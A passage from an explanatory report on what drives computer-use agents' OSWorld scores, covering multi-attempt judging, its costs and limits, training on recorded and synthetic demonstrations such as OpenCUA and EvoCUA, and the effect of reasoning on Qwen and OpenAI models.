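2. For every action, a model looks at the screenshot before it, the action itself, and a screenshot taken three seconds later. If the action used the mouse, the software marks the spot on the first image and adds a close-up of it from the second. The model then writes down what changed.
3. The software combines these notes into a short account of the attempt, together with the first and last screenshots.
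4. A judge model reads all ten accounts in a single prompt and picks one attempt, citing the differences that decided it.

The accounts rely on screenshots because an agent's own record can be wrong. For example, the record may show a click on "Save" when the agent missed the button.

With 100 steps per attempt, the results were:

| Model making the attempts | One attempt (average) | Ten attempts with a judge | Gain |
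|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 49.8% | 60.2% | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 | 62.6% | 69.9% | 7.3 |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, five attempts each | 64.3% | 72.6% | 8.3 |

The 64.3% in the last row is the average of GPT-5's 62.6% and Opus 4.5's 66.0%. Half of the ten attempts used to reach 72.6% came from GPT-5, so the difference between 66.0% and 72.6% doesn't measure what Opus 4.5 would gain from ten attempts of its own.

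Most of the benefit came from the first few attempts. The system scored 71.6% with two attempts from each model, and the other six attempts added only 1 point.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also tested several ways of judging the same kind of material, ten attempts by GPT-5 mini:

| How the judge worked | Score |
|---|---|
| No judge (average attempt) | 49.8% |
| Rated each attempt separately | 50.4% |
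| Compared summaries of each attempt | 55.0% |
| Compared screenshots | 56.0% |
| Compared captions of each screenshot | 56.8% |
| Compared accounts of what each action changed | 60.2% |

Rating attempts separately barely helped, perhaps because many failed attempts look plausible until the judge compares them with a better one. Using accounts of changes raised the score 3.4 points above the next best method's. The comparison with screenshots is a little unfair because the judge received only five from each attempt.

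Other design choices mattered less. Requiring the judge to cite the accounts added about 1 point. Showing the judge all the attempts together, instead of in a series of one-on-one comparisons, added 0.9 to 4.4 points in tests with two to five attempts.

A strong judge can also raise a weak agent's score. An open Qwen3-VL model averaged 33.3% with one attempt and 40.9% when it judged ten of its own attempts. When GPT-5 wrote the accounts and judged the attempts, the score rose to 51.5%. More than half of the 18-point gain therefore depended on using a second, stronger model.

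Some of the gain may be specific to OSWorld. The judge's instructions include reminders such as closing Chrome's settings tab so that changes take effect. They also favour an attempt that declares the task impossible if no other attempt satisfies the request, which suits a test with about 30 impossible tasks. But the method also helped on other tests. Using three attempts raised GPT-5's score from 50.2% to 56.6% on WindowsAgentArena and from 68.1% to 71.6% on AndroidWorld, a test of phone tasks.

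### Possible success and selected success

If an agent has a probability p of completing a task, and its attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in N attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

GPT-5 in Agent S3 succeeds on 62.6% of tasks in a single attempt. If every task had that same chance of success and attempts were independent, at least one of four attempts would succeed on 98.0% of tasks, and at least one of ten on over 99.99%. In practice, at least one of four attempts succeeded on only 74.7% of tasks.

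The judge's results imply a similar ceiling for ten attempts. On 159 of the 361 tasks, some attempts passed and others failed, and the judge picked a passing one 78.4% of the time, or on about 125 tasks. Its overall score of 69.9% is about 252 tasks, so roughly 128 tasks must have passed on all ten attempts, and the remaining 74 or so failed on all ten. A perfect judge would have passed those 128 tasks and all 159 with mixed results, for a score of about 79.5%.

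The formula's estimate is far too high because it assumes that all tasks are equally difficult. If an agent has a 95% chance of completing one task and a 5% chance of completing another, its average is 50%, and the formula gives a 99.9% chance of success within ten attempts. The actual chance is nearly 100% on the easy task but only 40% on the hard one, which averages 70%. Attempts can also fail together for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a faulty checker or a website that is blocking visitors that day.

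The judge then loses part of the remaining gain. Behavior Judge scored 69.9%, while picking at random would have scored 62.6% and a perfect judge would have scored 79.5%. Behavior Judge therefore gained 7.3 of the possible 16.9 points over random choice, or about 43%.

Some of the judge's apparent mistakes may be due to flaws in the benchmark. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues reviewed the 35 tasks on which the judge had picked a failed attempt and concluded that only 12 were real errors. Eight of those came from inaccurate accounts of the attempts. In one, the model recorded a photo's vibrancy setting as 17 instead of −17. In the other four, the agent had trouble passing work between code and the screen, and the judge preferred attempts with more visible activity.

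On this view, the judge was right on 92.8% of the 159 tasks rather than 78.4%. The higher figure is probably an overestimate, because the researchers rechecked only the tasks the judge had been marked wrong on.

More varied attempts make it more likely that at least one succeeds, but they don't necessarily raise the score, which depends on the attempt a judge picks. When GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 and Opus 4.5 each made one attempt, at least one succeeded on 80.5% of tasks, and the judge's picks scored 68.4%. When Opus 4.5 made all four attempts, those figures were 74.5% and 69.9%.

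The gap also appears outside computer use. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents often produced a correct attempt and then failed to select it. In tests of software repair and function calls, *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) found that a larger judge model brought no substantial improvement.

### Costs, resets and actions that can't be undone

One GPT-5 attempt at an OSWorld task cost an average of $0.72. Writing the accounts cost $0.11 and judging cost $0.03. Ten attempts cost about $7 to $8 per task, depending on whether the $0.11 covers one account or all ten. The extra attempts completed about 26 more of the 361 tasks, at roughly $90 to $105 for each additional success, compared with about $1.15 per completed task for single attempts.

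The attempts can run at the same time, so the delay doesn't grow in proportion to the cost. An attempt took 15 minutes on average, and writing the accounts and judging took another 11. Those last two stages typically took closer to five minutes, but a few slow responses raised the average.

A developer with a fixed amount of computation has to choose between longer attempts and more attempts. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that a single attempt was best when steps were scarce, because splitting the steps left each attempt with too few to finish a task. But four attempts sharing 200 steps beat a single attempt with 100 by about 4 points. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) proposes making this choice by estimating how much the current attempt would improve with more computation.

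Repeated attempts also need identical starting points. This is easy on OSWorld, where testers can copy and reset the virtual machine, but not on someone's own computer, where simultaneous attempts would interfere with one another. Copying the computer doesn't help if the task affects a shared online service. Ten attempts to email an invoice could send ten invoices, even though the judge selects only one attempt.

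*Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) describes a possible solution. The agent makes its attempts inside a world model, which predicts and scores their outcomes. Only the highest-scoring attempt runs on the real system. With GPT-5.4, increasing the number of simulated attempts from 1 to 16 raised the success rate from 52.3% to 65.3% on AppWorld, a test in which agents operate simulated apps through code.

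Desktop software may be harder to simulate, because a small error in a predicted screen could make later clicks miss. Even accurate predictions may not help a desktop judge much. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, showing the judge the real result of each proposed action added at most 1.3 points, although they compared single actions, not whole attempts.

### Have single attempts overtaken ten?

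Yutori's August 2026 list has only two entries that used multiple attempts, both from Agent S3: 69.9% in October 2025 and 72.6% in December 2025. In February 2026, Lenovo's HIPPO scored 74.5% with a single attempt, using Opus 4.5, one of the two models Agent S3 had used to reach 72.6%. By April, Kimi K2.6 and Holo3 had also passed 72.6% with single attempts and no framework.

Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% with one attempt at each task. GPT-5 would have scored 79.5% with ten attempts at each task and a perfect judge to choose among them. Unless changes to the tasks explain the difference, Fable 5 must have completed at least about 20 tasks that GPT-5 failed all ten times. Newer models are therefore not just more consistent on tasks that older models sometimes completed.

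No verified score shows how much ten attempts would add to Fable 5's result. They could add at most 14 points, and probably far fewer because some tasks are faulty. Repeated attempts could raise scores more on OSWorld 2.0, where the best agent fails about four tasks in five. But each attempt there can take hundreds of steps, so it would cost more to run and the judge would have much more to check.

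## How much comes from training on recorded and synthetic demonstrations?

Training centred on demonstrations raised several open models from about 5% on OSWorld to between 27% and 45% in 2025. Models that already have interface training gain much less. In the best-documented case, a model that started at 41% gained about 6 points from imitating successful trajectories. It is unknown how much of the leading models' improvement came from demonstrations, but the results from open models suggest that imitation is more useful for raising weak agents to middling scores than for raising good agents to top scores.

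### Where trajectories come from

The most direct way to collect demonstrations is to record people at work. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) describes a tool that runs in the background on a person's own computer and saves screen video, mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree. The person then reviews the recording, describes the goal and uploads it.

Agents can also generate demonstrations by following web tutorials. The AgentTrek project collected 10,398 trajectories this way, averaging 12 steps each, according to a comparison by Wang and colleagues.

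Another approach is to let an agent explore a program first, then have a model write an instruction that fits what the agent did. The task is certain to be possible because the agent has just done it. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists several datasets made this way, including OS-Genesis, which used GPT-4o as the teacher, and the much larger Insta, with 150,000 examples. Exploration wanders, however, so *Davinci-Tool* (2026), which concerns agents that call software tools rather than use a screen, adds a second run. The agent repeats the task with hints from the first run, and the developers leave the hints out of the training data.

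Developers can also copy a stronger agent by running it on many tasks and training their own model on the trajectories. The training data for OpenCUA-72B included 8,000 trajectories from o3 with Jedi.

Finally, YouTube has a huge supply of people demonstrating software, but the videos don't come with a list of clicks. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *VideoAgentTrek*, recover the clicks in three stages:

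1. A small model finds the stretches of video in which someone is using a program, mainly by looking for a mouse cursor. This kept 7,377 of about 10,000 hours.
2. One model marks when each action starts and ends and what type it is. Another works out the details, such as the coordinates of a click or the text someone typed. Both learned from OpenCUA's recordings, in which the true actions are known.
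3. GPT-5 writes a short reason for each action, using the screens before and after it and a transcript of what the presenter was saying.

From 39,000 videos, the system extracted 1.52 million steps. OpenCUA's public dataset has about 420,000.

### One training record

In one of OpenCUA's tasks, the agent has to open a document, find the first word of the second paragraph, look it up on Wikipedia and add the description as a footnote. Each step of the recording becomes a separate training example. The example for the fifth step contains:

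- the instruction
- a line of text for each of the first two steps (opening the document and selecting the word "Travelers")
- a screenshot and a line of text for each of the next two (copying the word and switching to a Google tab)
- the current screenshot, which shows "gpt" in Google's search box
- the response to imitate: a long paragraph of reasoning, a description of the next action, and the command `click(x=0.157, y=0.1229)`

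The coordinates are fractions of the screen's width and height. On a full-HD screen, the click lands about 301 pixels from the left and 133 from the top.

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model to make that response more likely. It minimises

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is everything in the example before the response and yₜ is the response's t-th token. The formula rewards the model for matching the recorded response. It contains no term for whether the footnote ends up in the document.

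### How OpenCUA turned recordings into training data

XLANG Lab built OpenCUA with Moonshot AI and three universities. Their public dataset has 22,625 tasks, about 12,000 from Windows and 5,000 each from macOS and Ubuntu. It covers more than 140 applications and 190 websites, and the average task takes 18.6 steps. The team says none of the tasks overlap with OSWorld's.

Collecting the data took six months and cost about $32,000, or $1.40 per task. Roughly $20,000 of that paid for the recordings, which annotators made at about ten an hour. The two smaller Qwen2.5-based models, OpenCUA-7B and OpenCUA-32B, were trained on 41,428 trajectories, including many Ubuntu recordings that Moonshot AI did not release.

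A raw recording can contain thousands of mouse movements and key presses. The team's software merges them into actions such as "drag" or "type this text", then pairs each action with a screenshot. For a click, it uses a screenshot taken before the mouse started moving. A later screenshot would show the cursor already on the correct button, and the model could learn to look for the cursor instead.

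Training a model directly on 27,000 of these trajectories produced a score of only 4.4%, no better than Qwen2.5-VL-72B achieves with no such training. What the recordings lacked was any account of why the person did each thing. Wang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet add one, in three roles:

1. A reflector compares the screens before and after each action. If the action was wrong or unnecessary, it explains why, and training skips that step. Otherwise, it describes what changed.
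2. A generator writes the reasoning for each correct action. It sees the goal, the earlier actions and the reflections, along with a red marker and a close-up showing where the person clicked.
3. A summariser rewrites vague goals more precisely and rates the whole trajectory.

The team deliberately accepted recordings with mistakes in them. If someone opens the wrong menu and then closes it, the model learns the reasoning and action that corrected the mistake, but doesn't learn to open the wrong menu.

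The ablations used Qwen2-VL-7B, a small model, apparently with a limit of 15 steps:

| Change to the training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adding reflection to shorter reasoning | 11.5% | 15.3% |
| Mixing three levels of detail instead of using one | 13.1% | 18.5% |

The three levels are the action alone, the action with reasoning, and the action with reasoning and a description of the screen. Training on all three helped, even though the model used only one during the test. Which one it used mattered less. The model scored 16.9% with actions alone, 18.5% with reasoning, and 17.6% with reasoning and descriptions, and differences that small could easily be chance. Giving the model three screenshots instead of one also helped a lot, but a fourth and fifth added little.

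A model trained with the full recipe scored 18.5%, compared with 4.4% for one trained on about the same number of trajectories alone. XLANG Lab's claim that human recordings explain the success of models like OpenCUA is therefore only partly right. The recordings supplied the actions, but training on them helped very little without the reasoning that Claude added.

### The same models before and after training

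| Starting model | Before | After OpenCUA's training | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 10.3% | 17.7% | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.5% (steps not listed) | 26.6% | 22.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 3.9% | 34.8% | 30.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 5.0% | 45.0% | 40.0 |

All the other scores are from OSWorld-Verified with 100 steps. Lu and colleagues report the 4.5%, and Wang and colleagues report the rest. The trained scores for the three Qwen-based models are averages of three runs.

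Demonstrations account for only part of these gains. Only about 20% of OpenCUA-7B's training data was trajectories. Another 20% taught it to locate things on the screen, and the remaining 60% was general material such as mathematics, reading text in images and following instructions. OpenCUA-32B was first trained on 35 billion tokens of general and screen-location data, then mainly on trajectories, which is closer to a second round of pretraining than to simple imitation. OpenCUA-72B was trained on several times more data than that, including the trajectories from o3 and Jedi, so its 10-point lead over OpenCUA-32B could come from its size, the extra data or the stronger teacher.

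Demonstrations weren't the only way to reach these scores in 2025 either. o3 scored 51.0% when paired with Jedi, a model trained only to locate items on the screen. OpenAI may have trained o3 on its own trajectories, but if it didn't, reasoning and accurate pointing were enough to do what OpenCUA-72B learned to do from demonstrations. The 40-point gain is therefore an estimate of how much demonstrations can help a model that lacks these skills, not of how much they contributed to the 78-point rise.

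### EvoCUA's synthetic tasks and filtered attempts

EvoCUA, from the Chinese delivery company Meituan and several universities, was trained mostly without human recordings. Yutori's list has verified scores of 50.3% for an earlier version and 56.7% with 50 steps for a later one. The later version started from Qwen3-VL-32B, a general model that already scored 41.0% with 100 steps.

*EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to generate tasks. The model receives a type of user, a skill and some files, for example a teacher, slide design and an unfinished presentation. It writes both an instruction and a program that checks whether an agent has carried it out. The system runs the program on a virtual machine and returns any errors to the model, which tries again until the program works. A separate agent then attempts the task. If the checking program and an AI judge often disagree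 about the results, people inspect the task. The team also removed tasks whose instructions, starting setup or checking code resembled OSWorld's. This process produced tens of thousands of tasks. *CUA-Gym* offers a similar open collection of 32,122 tasks, designed for reinforcement learning.

The training then had three main stages:

1. **Cold start.** The model imitates about 1,000 good trajectories to learn the available actions and a consistent way of reasoning.
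2. **Rejection sampling.** The model attempts the synthetic tasks many times, the checking programs discard the failures, and the model trains on its own successes. Tasks that it already passes reliably get few attempts, and tasks that it sometimes fails get more. A judge model also removes unnecessary steps from the successful trajectories.
3. **Learning from failures.** The system compares a failed attempt with a successful one and finds the first step where they part. Training makes the better action more likely relative to the worse one. It does the same for the step after the mistake, where stopping to reflect is better than carrying on. This method is called direct preference optimisation.

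The team then repeated the second and third stages. They report how much each change added, for EvoCUA-32B and for a version built on OpenCUA-72B:

| Change | From Qwen3-VL-32B (points) | From OpenCUA-72B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| More complete set of actions | 4.84 | – |
| Cold start | 2.62 | 2.14 |
| Rejection sampling | 3.13 | 3.69 |
| Learning from failures | 3.21 | 3.02 |
| Second round | 1.90 | 1.82 |
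| Total | 15.70 | 10.67 |

EvoCUA-32B's largest single improvement was a one-time gain from adding missing actions, rather than from better behaviour. The standard set of actions had no way to hold down Shift while clicking, for example, which some spreadsheet tasks require. OpenCUA-72B's action format already supported such combinations, so it could not gain from this change.

Cold start and rejection sampling, the two stages that rely on imitation, added 5.75 points, or 37% of the total gain. Learning from failures contributed 20%. Two starting models gave similar results, which makes the pattern more believable, but each stage's gain is small enough that chance could have changed it noticeably.

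### Does more data keep helping?

Data-scaling curves are easiest to compare by the gain per doubling. When Wang and colleagues increased the training set for Qwen2-VL-7B from 7,000 trajectories to 27,000, its score rose from 9.8% to 18.5%:

- Number of doublings: log₂(27,000 / 7,000) = 1.95
- Gain per doubling: (18.5 − 9.8) / 1.95 = 4.5 points

The same calculation works for their other curves, which report relative gains averaged over three tests. It also works for the rejection-sampling experiments by Xue and colleagues, which used an early version of the system built on OpenCUA-72B and counted training samples rather than whole trajectories.

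| Data | Range | Total gain | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA, all platforms | 7,000 to 27,000 trajectories | 8.7 points | 4.5 points |
| OpenCUA, Ubuntu only | 3,000 to 10,000 trajectories | 72% (relative) | 37% (relative) |
| OpenCUA, Windows and macOS only | 3,000 to 14,000 trajectories | 125% (relative) | 44% (relative) |
| EvoCUA, first to second round | 20,000 to 226,000 samples | 4.2 points | 1.2 points |
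| EvoCUA, second to third round | 226,000 to 1 million samples | 1.3 points | 0.6 points |

OpenCUA's curves rise steadily over the ranges tested, and the endpoints alone don't show a bend. EvoCUA's gain per doubling fell by half, but its rounds aren't cleanly comparable, because the second continued from the first while the third started again from OpenCUA-72B. Xue and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to noisy data and samples from older versions of the model, and expect further gains if they can fix both. That is plausible, but they haven't shown it.

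Even OpenCUA's steeper curve doesn't account for the top scores. If the small model kept gaining 4.5 points per doubling, it would need about 15 more doublings, or nearly 900 million trajectories, to reach Claude Fable 5's 86.0%. The leading models must also have relied on something else, such as a stronger starting model or a different kind of training.

The first demonstrations are often the most valuable. *ANCHOR* (2026) generates new trajectories that branch off from existing ones, and training on 1,000 of them raised GLM-4.1V-9B's score on OSWorld from 0.47% to 7.01%. This gain can't be expressed per doubling of the data because the starting amount was zero, but no later thousand is likely to multiply the score by 15.

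Training on video has raised scores less per step. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 9.3% after training on human demonstrations alone and 15.8% when Lu and colleagues trained it on 1.52 million steps from videos before the demonstrations. Part of that increase seems to come from extra computation during the test. OpenCUA-7B started from the same model and reached 26.6%, though with far more training overall. Videos could still add variety, since they cover hundreds of applications and require little human labour.

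The starting model affects the gain from training more than any of these differences in data. OpenCUA's training raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B by 30.9 points, while EvoCUA's raised Qwen3-VL-32B by 15.7. The gap is wider in log-odds (2.58 against 0.63), so Qwen3-VL having less room to improve doesn't fully explain it. EvoCUA's demonstrations probably repeated some of what Qwen3-VL had already learned from interface data in pretraining.

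### The limits of imitation

A model that imitates perfectly can only be as good as its teacher. OpenCUA-72B scored 45.0%, below o3 with Jedi at 51.0% but well above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote the reasoning in its training data and scored 35.6%. It could surpass Claude because the actions in that data came mainly from people. Filtering can also raise the limit on a student's performance. If a teacher succeeds half the time and the student is trained only on the successes, its training examples are better than the teacher's average attempt.

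Small errors that add up probably held OpenCUA back more than the teacher's ability did. People checked every recorded task before it entered the dataset, so far more than 45% of the demonstrations succeeded. On a test built from its own dataset, OpenCUA-32B chose an acceptable action 79.1% of the time. If every action had to be acceptable, it would complete only about 1.6% of tasks with 17.6 steps, the average length in that test. Its OSWorld score is much higher because many of those tasks are shorter and many mistakes are recoverable. But after a mistake, the agent may face a screen that appears in none of the recordings, where imitation gives it little guidance.

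Training on a model's own successes avoids some of this, since the screens are ones the model actually reaches. But it can't teach the model a task it never completes. OpenCUA-72B passed 45.0% of tasks in an average run and 53.0% in at least one of three runs. If these were the training tasks, training on the successful attempts could raise the average by about 8 points. Xue and colleagues found that successful trajectories contain little new information for this reason, while failures contain more but need careful processing.

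Demonstrations can also pass on the habits of the people who made them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators may not have known the most efficient methods, such as keyboard shortcuts or scripts. An OpenCUA model lacked knowledge of a spreadsheet's bulk-fill feature, so when it had to fill blank cells with the value above, it edited them one at a time. It failed another task because it lacked knowledge of the VLOOKUP function. The length of the training examples also matters. EvoCUA-32B gained about 16 points when its limit rose from 15 steps to 50, but much less beyond that. Its developers attribute the smaller gain to a shortage of training trajectories longer than 50 steps.

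Narrow training can damage other skills. EvoCUA-32B fell from 78.1% to 68.1% on MMMU, a test of general knowledge with images, and from 57.1% to 49.8% on the pointing test ScreenSpot-Pro. Its developers attribute the drops to general training data that didn't match the model's style of reasoning. They had originally chosen that data for the version based on OpenCUA-72B, whose scores stayed about the same on most of these tests.

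Coverage of applications may be the hardest limit to remove. Nearly half of OpenCUA's data involves the web, and only 12.9% of its tasks require professional knowledge. *SEAgent* notes that models trained on human-labelled data often struggle with new and specialised software. Some knowledge carries over between operating systems. Adding Windows and macOS recordings helped OpenCUA on Ubuntu, and *ANCHOR* found that Windows trajectories hurt slightly in small datasets but helped in larger ones. But variety alone isn't enough. *ScaleCUA* (2025) combined data from agents and human experts on six platforms, yet its 32-billion-parameter model scored 17.7% with a 50-step limit, about half of OpenCUA-32B's score under the same limit.

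Developers now try to choose new data that fills gaps in what their agents can do. In *Qwen-CUA* (2026), the team identifies which kinds of software each version of the model handles badly, then changes both the demonstrations and the practice tasks before training the next one. *OS-Wizard* had its largest gains on specialised professional programs, where ordinary recordings are scarce. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes collecting more trajectories in the same environments from adding new environments. By that distinction, another 20,000 recordings of familiar programs would mostly make an agent better at those programs, while each new program needs its own supply of tasks and a working copy to practise on.

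## How much comes from training models to reason?

Turning on reasoning adds 13 to 23 points to the OSWorld scores of two recent OpenAI models. In 2025, replacing GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3 as an agent's planner added about 22 points. In Alibaba's Qwen models, the effect of turning on reasoning ranges from a gain of 7 points to a loss of 15. It is unknown how much reasoning adds to the Claude models near the top of the leaderboard. The gains from reasoning overlap with those from stronger underlying models.

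### Learned reasoning and written thoughts

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers. Developers usually train it by reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program can check, and the training doesn't have to involve a screen. The reward depends only on the final answer, so the model can develop any way of working that leads to correct answers, such as checking a result or trying another method.

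An agent can also learn to reason by imitating written thoughts in recorded trajectories, such as the ones that Claude added to OpenCUA's recordings.

If reasoning learned from mathematics carries over to software, computer-use agents will benefit whenever a laboratory improves its general reasoning training. Training on written thoughts, by contrast, requires trajectories to attach them to, so it is still subject to the limits of demonstration data.

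### From GPT-4o to o3

The cleanest historical comparison uses the same pointing model, Jedi, with different planners. In May 2025, Xie and colleagues reported 27.0% for GPT-4o with Jedi on the original OSWorld, averaged over four runs with 100 steps. On the repaired test, GPT-4o with Jedi has a verified score of 29.3%, and Yutori lists a July 2025 score of 51.0% for o3 with Jedi.

| Planner | Alone, 15 steps | With Jedi, 15 steps | With Jedi, 50 steps | With Jedi, 100 steps |
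|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.0% (original test) | 26.8% | 27.0% | 29.3% |
| o3 | 9.1% | 42.4% | 50.6% | 51.0% |
| Gain (points) | 4.1 | 15.6 | 23.6 | 21.7 |

When each is paired with Jedi, o3 leads GPT-4o by more at 50 or 100 steps than at 15, perhaps because reasoning helps o3 use the extra steps to correct mistakes.

Reasoning alone was not enough. Without the Jedi pointing model, o3 scored 23.0% with 100 steps, less than GPT-4o scored with Jedi and only 15 steps. The first column shows the same limit with both planners at 15 steps, since the project page by Xie and colleagues gives GPT-4o's 5.0% as a 15-step score. Replacing GPT-4o with o3 added 4.1 points without Jedi and 15.6 with it.

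o3's odds of success were about twice GPT-4o's both without Jedi (a ratio of 1.9) and with it (2.0), so o3 added more points with Jedi mostly because the starting score was higher. Averaged over the two possible orders of adding o3 and Jedi, as in the Claude example, o3 accounts for about 10 of the 37 points gained at 15 steps and Jedi for about 28.

Those 10 points reflect everything OpenAI improved between the two models. o3 is almost a year newer than GPT-4o, and it may also have had better pretraining or more training on images. XLANG Lab's view that reasoning helps even without training aimed at computer use is plausible, but OpenAI hasn't published enough about o3's training to confirm it.

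### Turning reasoning on and off

Running the same model with and without reasoning avoids much of this problem. In *CUA-Lite*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a common platform for testing and training computer-use agents. Each model keeps its own harness, but all of them use the same environments and a standard set of screen actions.

The researchers tested seven Qwen models with reasoning on and off, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at three levels of reasoning effort. They used 332 OSWorld tasks, leaving out the impossible ones and those that need a Google account. Most scores come from one attempt per task. The table also includes scores on ScreenSpot-Pro, a pointing test. For the OpenAI models, "on" in the table means medium effort.

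| Model | OSWorld, off | OSWorld, on | ScreenSpot-Pro, off | ScreenSpot-Pro, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 23.6% | 29.8% | 58.3% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.1% | 32.4% | 55.2% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 34.3% | 41.5% | 57.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.0% | 29.6% | 57.7% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.6% | 36.6% | 58.1% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48.9% | 48.2% | 69.5% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 59.2% | 44.5% | 75.4% | 73.1% |
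| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 71.1% | 45.2% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.3% | 73.3% | 72.4% | 82.5% |

Without reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B scored 11 points more than GPT-5.5 on OSWorld and about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. With reasoning, both OpenAI models scored at least 12 points above Qwen3.8's better score. Reasoning therefore accounts for nearly all of their lead on OSWorld, but not on WindowsAgentArena, where GPT-5.6 Sol was already 14 points ahead without it.

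Reasoning lowered the ScreenSpot-Pro scores of all seven Qwen models, by as much as 18 points for the smallest. Two Qwen3.5 models improved slightly on OSWorld-G, another pointing test, but every Qwen model's average across the two tests fell. The GTA1 paper had also reported that written reasoning made its pointing model less accurate. The OpenAI models improved with reasoning, and GPT-5.5 gained 29 points on ScreenSpot-Pro.

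The smaller differences on OSWorld are hard to interpret. In a separate set of runs, Zhou and colleagues measured Qwen3-VL-8B at 34.2% instead of 28.1%, and Qwen3-VL-4B at 29.1% instead of 23.6%, gaps about as large as the apparent effect of reasoning on the same models. Still, reasoning probably did help that generation, since all three Qwen3-VL models improved and Alibaba measured a gain of 6.5 points for the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B. Qwen3.5 shows no consistent effect on OSWorld. The changes for Qwen3.8 and the two OpenAI models are too large to dismiss as noise.

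### Why would reasoning help some models and hurt others?

One clue is that reasoning changed the length of the attempts. With reasoning on, the OpenAI models took longer because they checked their work before stopping. Most of the Qwen models took fewer steps, and Qwen3.8's desktop attempts were 53% shorter. Qwen3.8 may have stopped too early or skipped checks. But its average score on four sets of phone tasks rose by 15 points, so reasoning doesn't lower its scores on every kind of task.

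OpenAI may have trained its models to reason while operating software, whereas Alibaba may have concentrated on other kinds of problems. The published account of Qwen3-VL's reinforcement learning doesn't mention live desktop software, which fits the explanation for Alibaba, but the explanation for OpenAI is a guess.

The "off" setting could also make the OpenAI models score lower than they would if OpenAI had trained them to act without reasoning. GPT-5.5 scored only 45.2% on ScreenSpot-Pro with reasoning off, less than a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. If GPT-5.5 had little training in acting without reasoning, its 23-point gain on OSWorld overstates how much reasoning training contributed. The gain could also understate that contribution, because a model may keep some of what it learned from reasoning training even when it writes no reasoning.

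Some of the differences could come from the test's design. The two versions of each Qwen3-VL model are separate models with different post-training, while Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 switch reasoning on and off within one model. Most runs also used greedy decoding, in which a model always outputs the most probable token. This can make a model repeat itself during long reasoning, so it may suit short answers better. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and several could be true at once.

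### Thoughts in the training data

Zhou and colleagues also tested written thoughts. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on successful trajectories from GPT-5.5, in one version with a thought before each action and in another with the thoughts removed. The desktop version used 5,000 trajectories. The scores are averages of three runs on tasks that weren't in the training data:

| Version of Qwen3.5-4B | Desktop | Browser | Phone |
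|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, reasoning off | 22.6% | 4.4% | 14.6% |
| Untrained, reasoning on | 27.1% | 14.8% | 13.9% |
| Trained on actions only | 37.2% | 48.7% | 21.4% |
| Trained on actions and thoughts | 44.8% | 60.0% | 26.8% |

The thoughts added 7.6 points on desktop tasks, about a third of the total gain from training. Each thought was a single line that the researchers had prompted GPT-5.5 to write before an action, not the model's internal reasoning.

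The benefit of training on thoughts depended on which model wrote them. When Qwen3.5-27B supplied the trajectories instead of GPT-5.5, the student scored 34.5% without the thoughts and 35.4% with them. The two teachers' actions were therefore almost equally useful, and most of GPT-5.5's advantage as a teacher came from its thoughts. Those thoughts may have been more accurate, or their one-line length may have made them easier for a small model to imitate than Qwen's longer reasoning.

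ByteDance's first paper on UI-TARS, from January 2025, suggests that written thoughts help most on unfamiliar tasks. It compared a 7-billion-parameter model acting directly with the same model writing a thought before each action. On three tests that resembled the model's training data, writing thoughts slightly lowered accuracy when the model generated one answer per step. On AndroidWorld, for which it had no matching training data, writing thoughts clearly raised its success rate. A model trained on similar tasks may gain little from reasoning about which button to press, and each extra sentence is another chance to make a mistake.

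### Longer thinking or more interaction

An agent can use extra computation to reason longer before each action or to take more actions. Longer reasoning works with information the agent already has, while opening another menu or page can reveal something new.

Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, compared the two with Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, on 62 tasks from WebArena, a test that uses self-hosted websites. Writing brief reasoning before each action raised the success rate from 14.8% to 23.8%. The researchers then tried three ways of using more computation:

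- **More interaction.** When the agent declared that it had finished, a prompt told it to think again and continue if necessary. It changed its decision about a quarter of the time, and its success rate rose to at least 28%.
- **Longer thinking.** A prompt told the agent to wait and think again before each action. It changed its action only 15% of the time, and its success rate levelled off at about 26%.
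- **Voting.** The agent proposed three, five or seven actions at each step and took the most common one. This used the most computation and helped least.

A little reasoning helped a great deal, but adding more helped less than letting the agent keep acting. Rechecking also helped only up to a point. Too many prompts to recheck confused the agent, which sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

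The comparison slightly understates how much thinking helps. The prompt to continue also made the agent reconsider its work, so some of the gain from that prompt came from reasoning. And telling Gemma to wait is a weak substitute for training a model to reason well, so the result may not hold for o3 or GPT-5.5.

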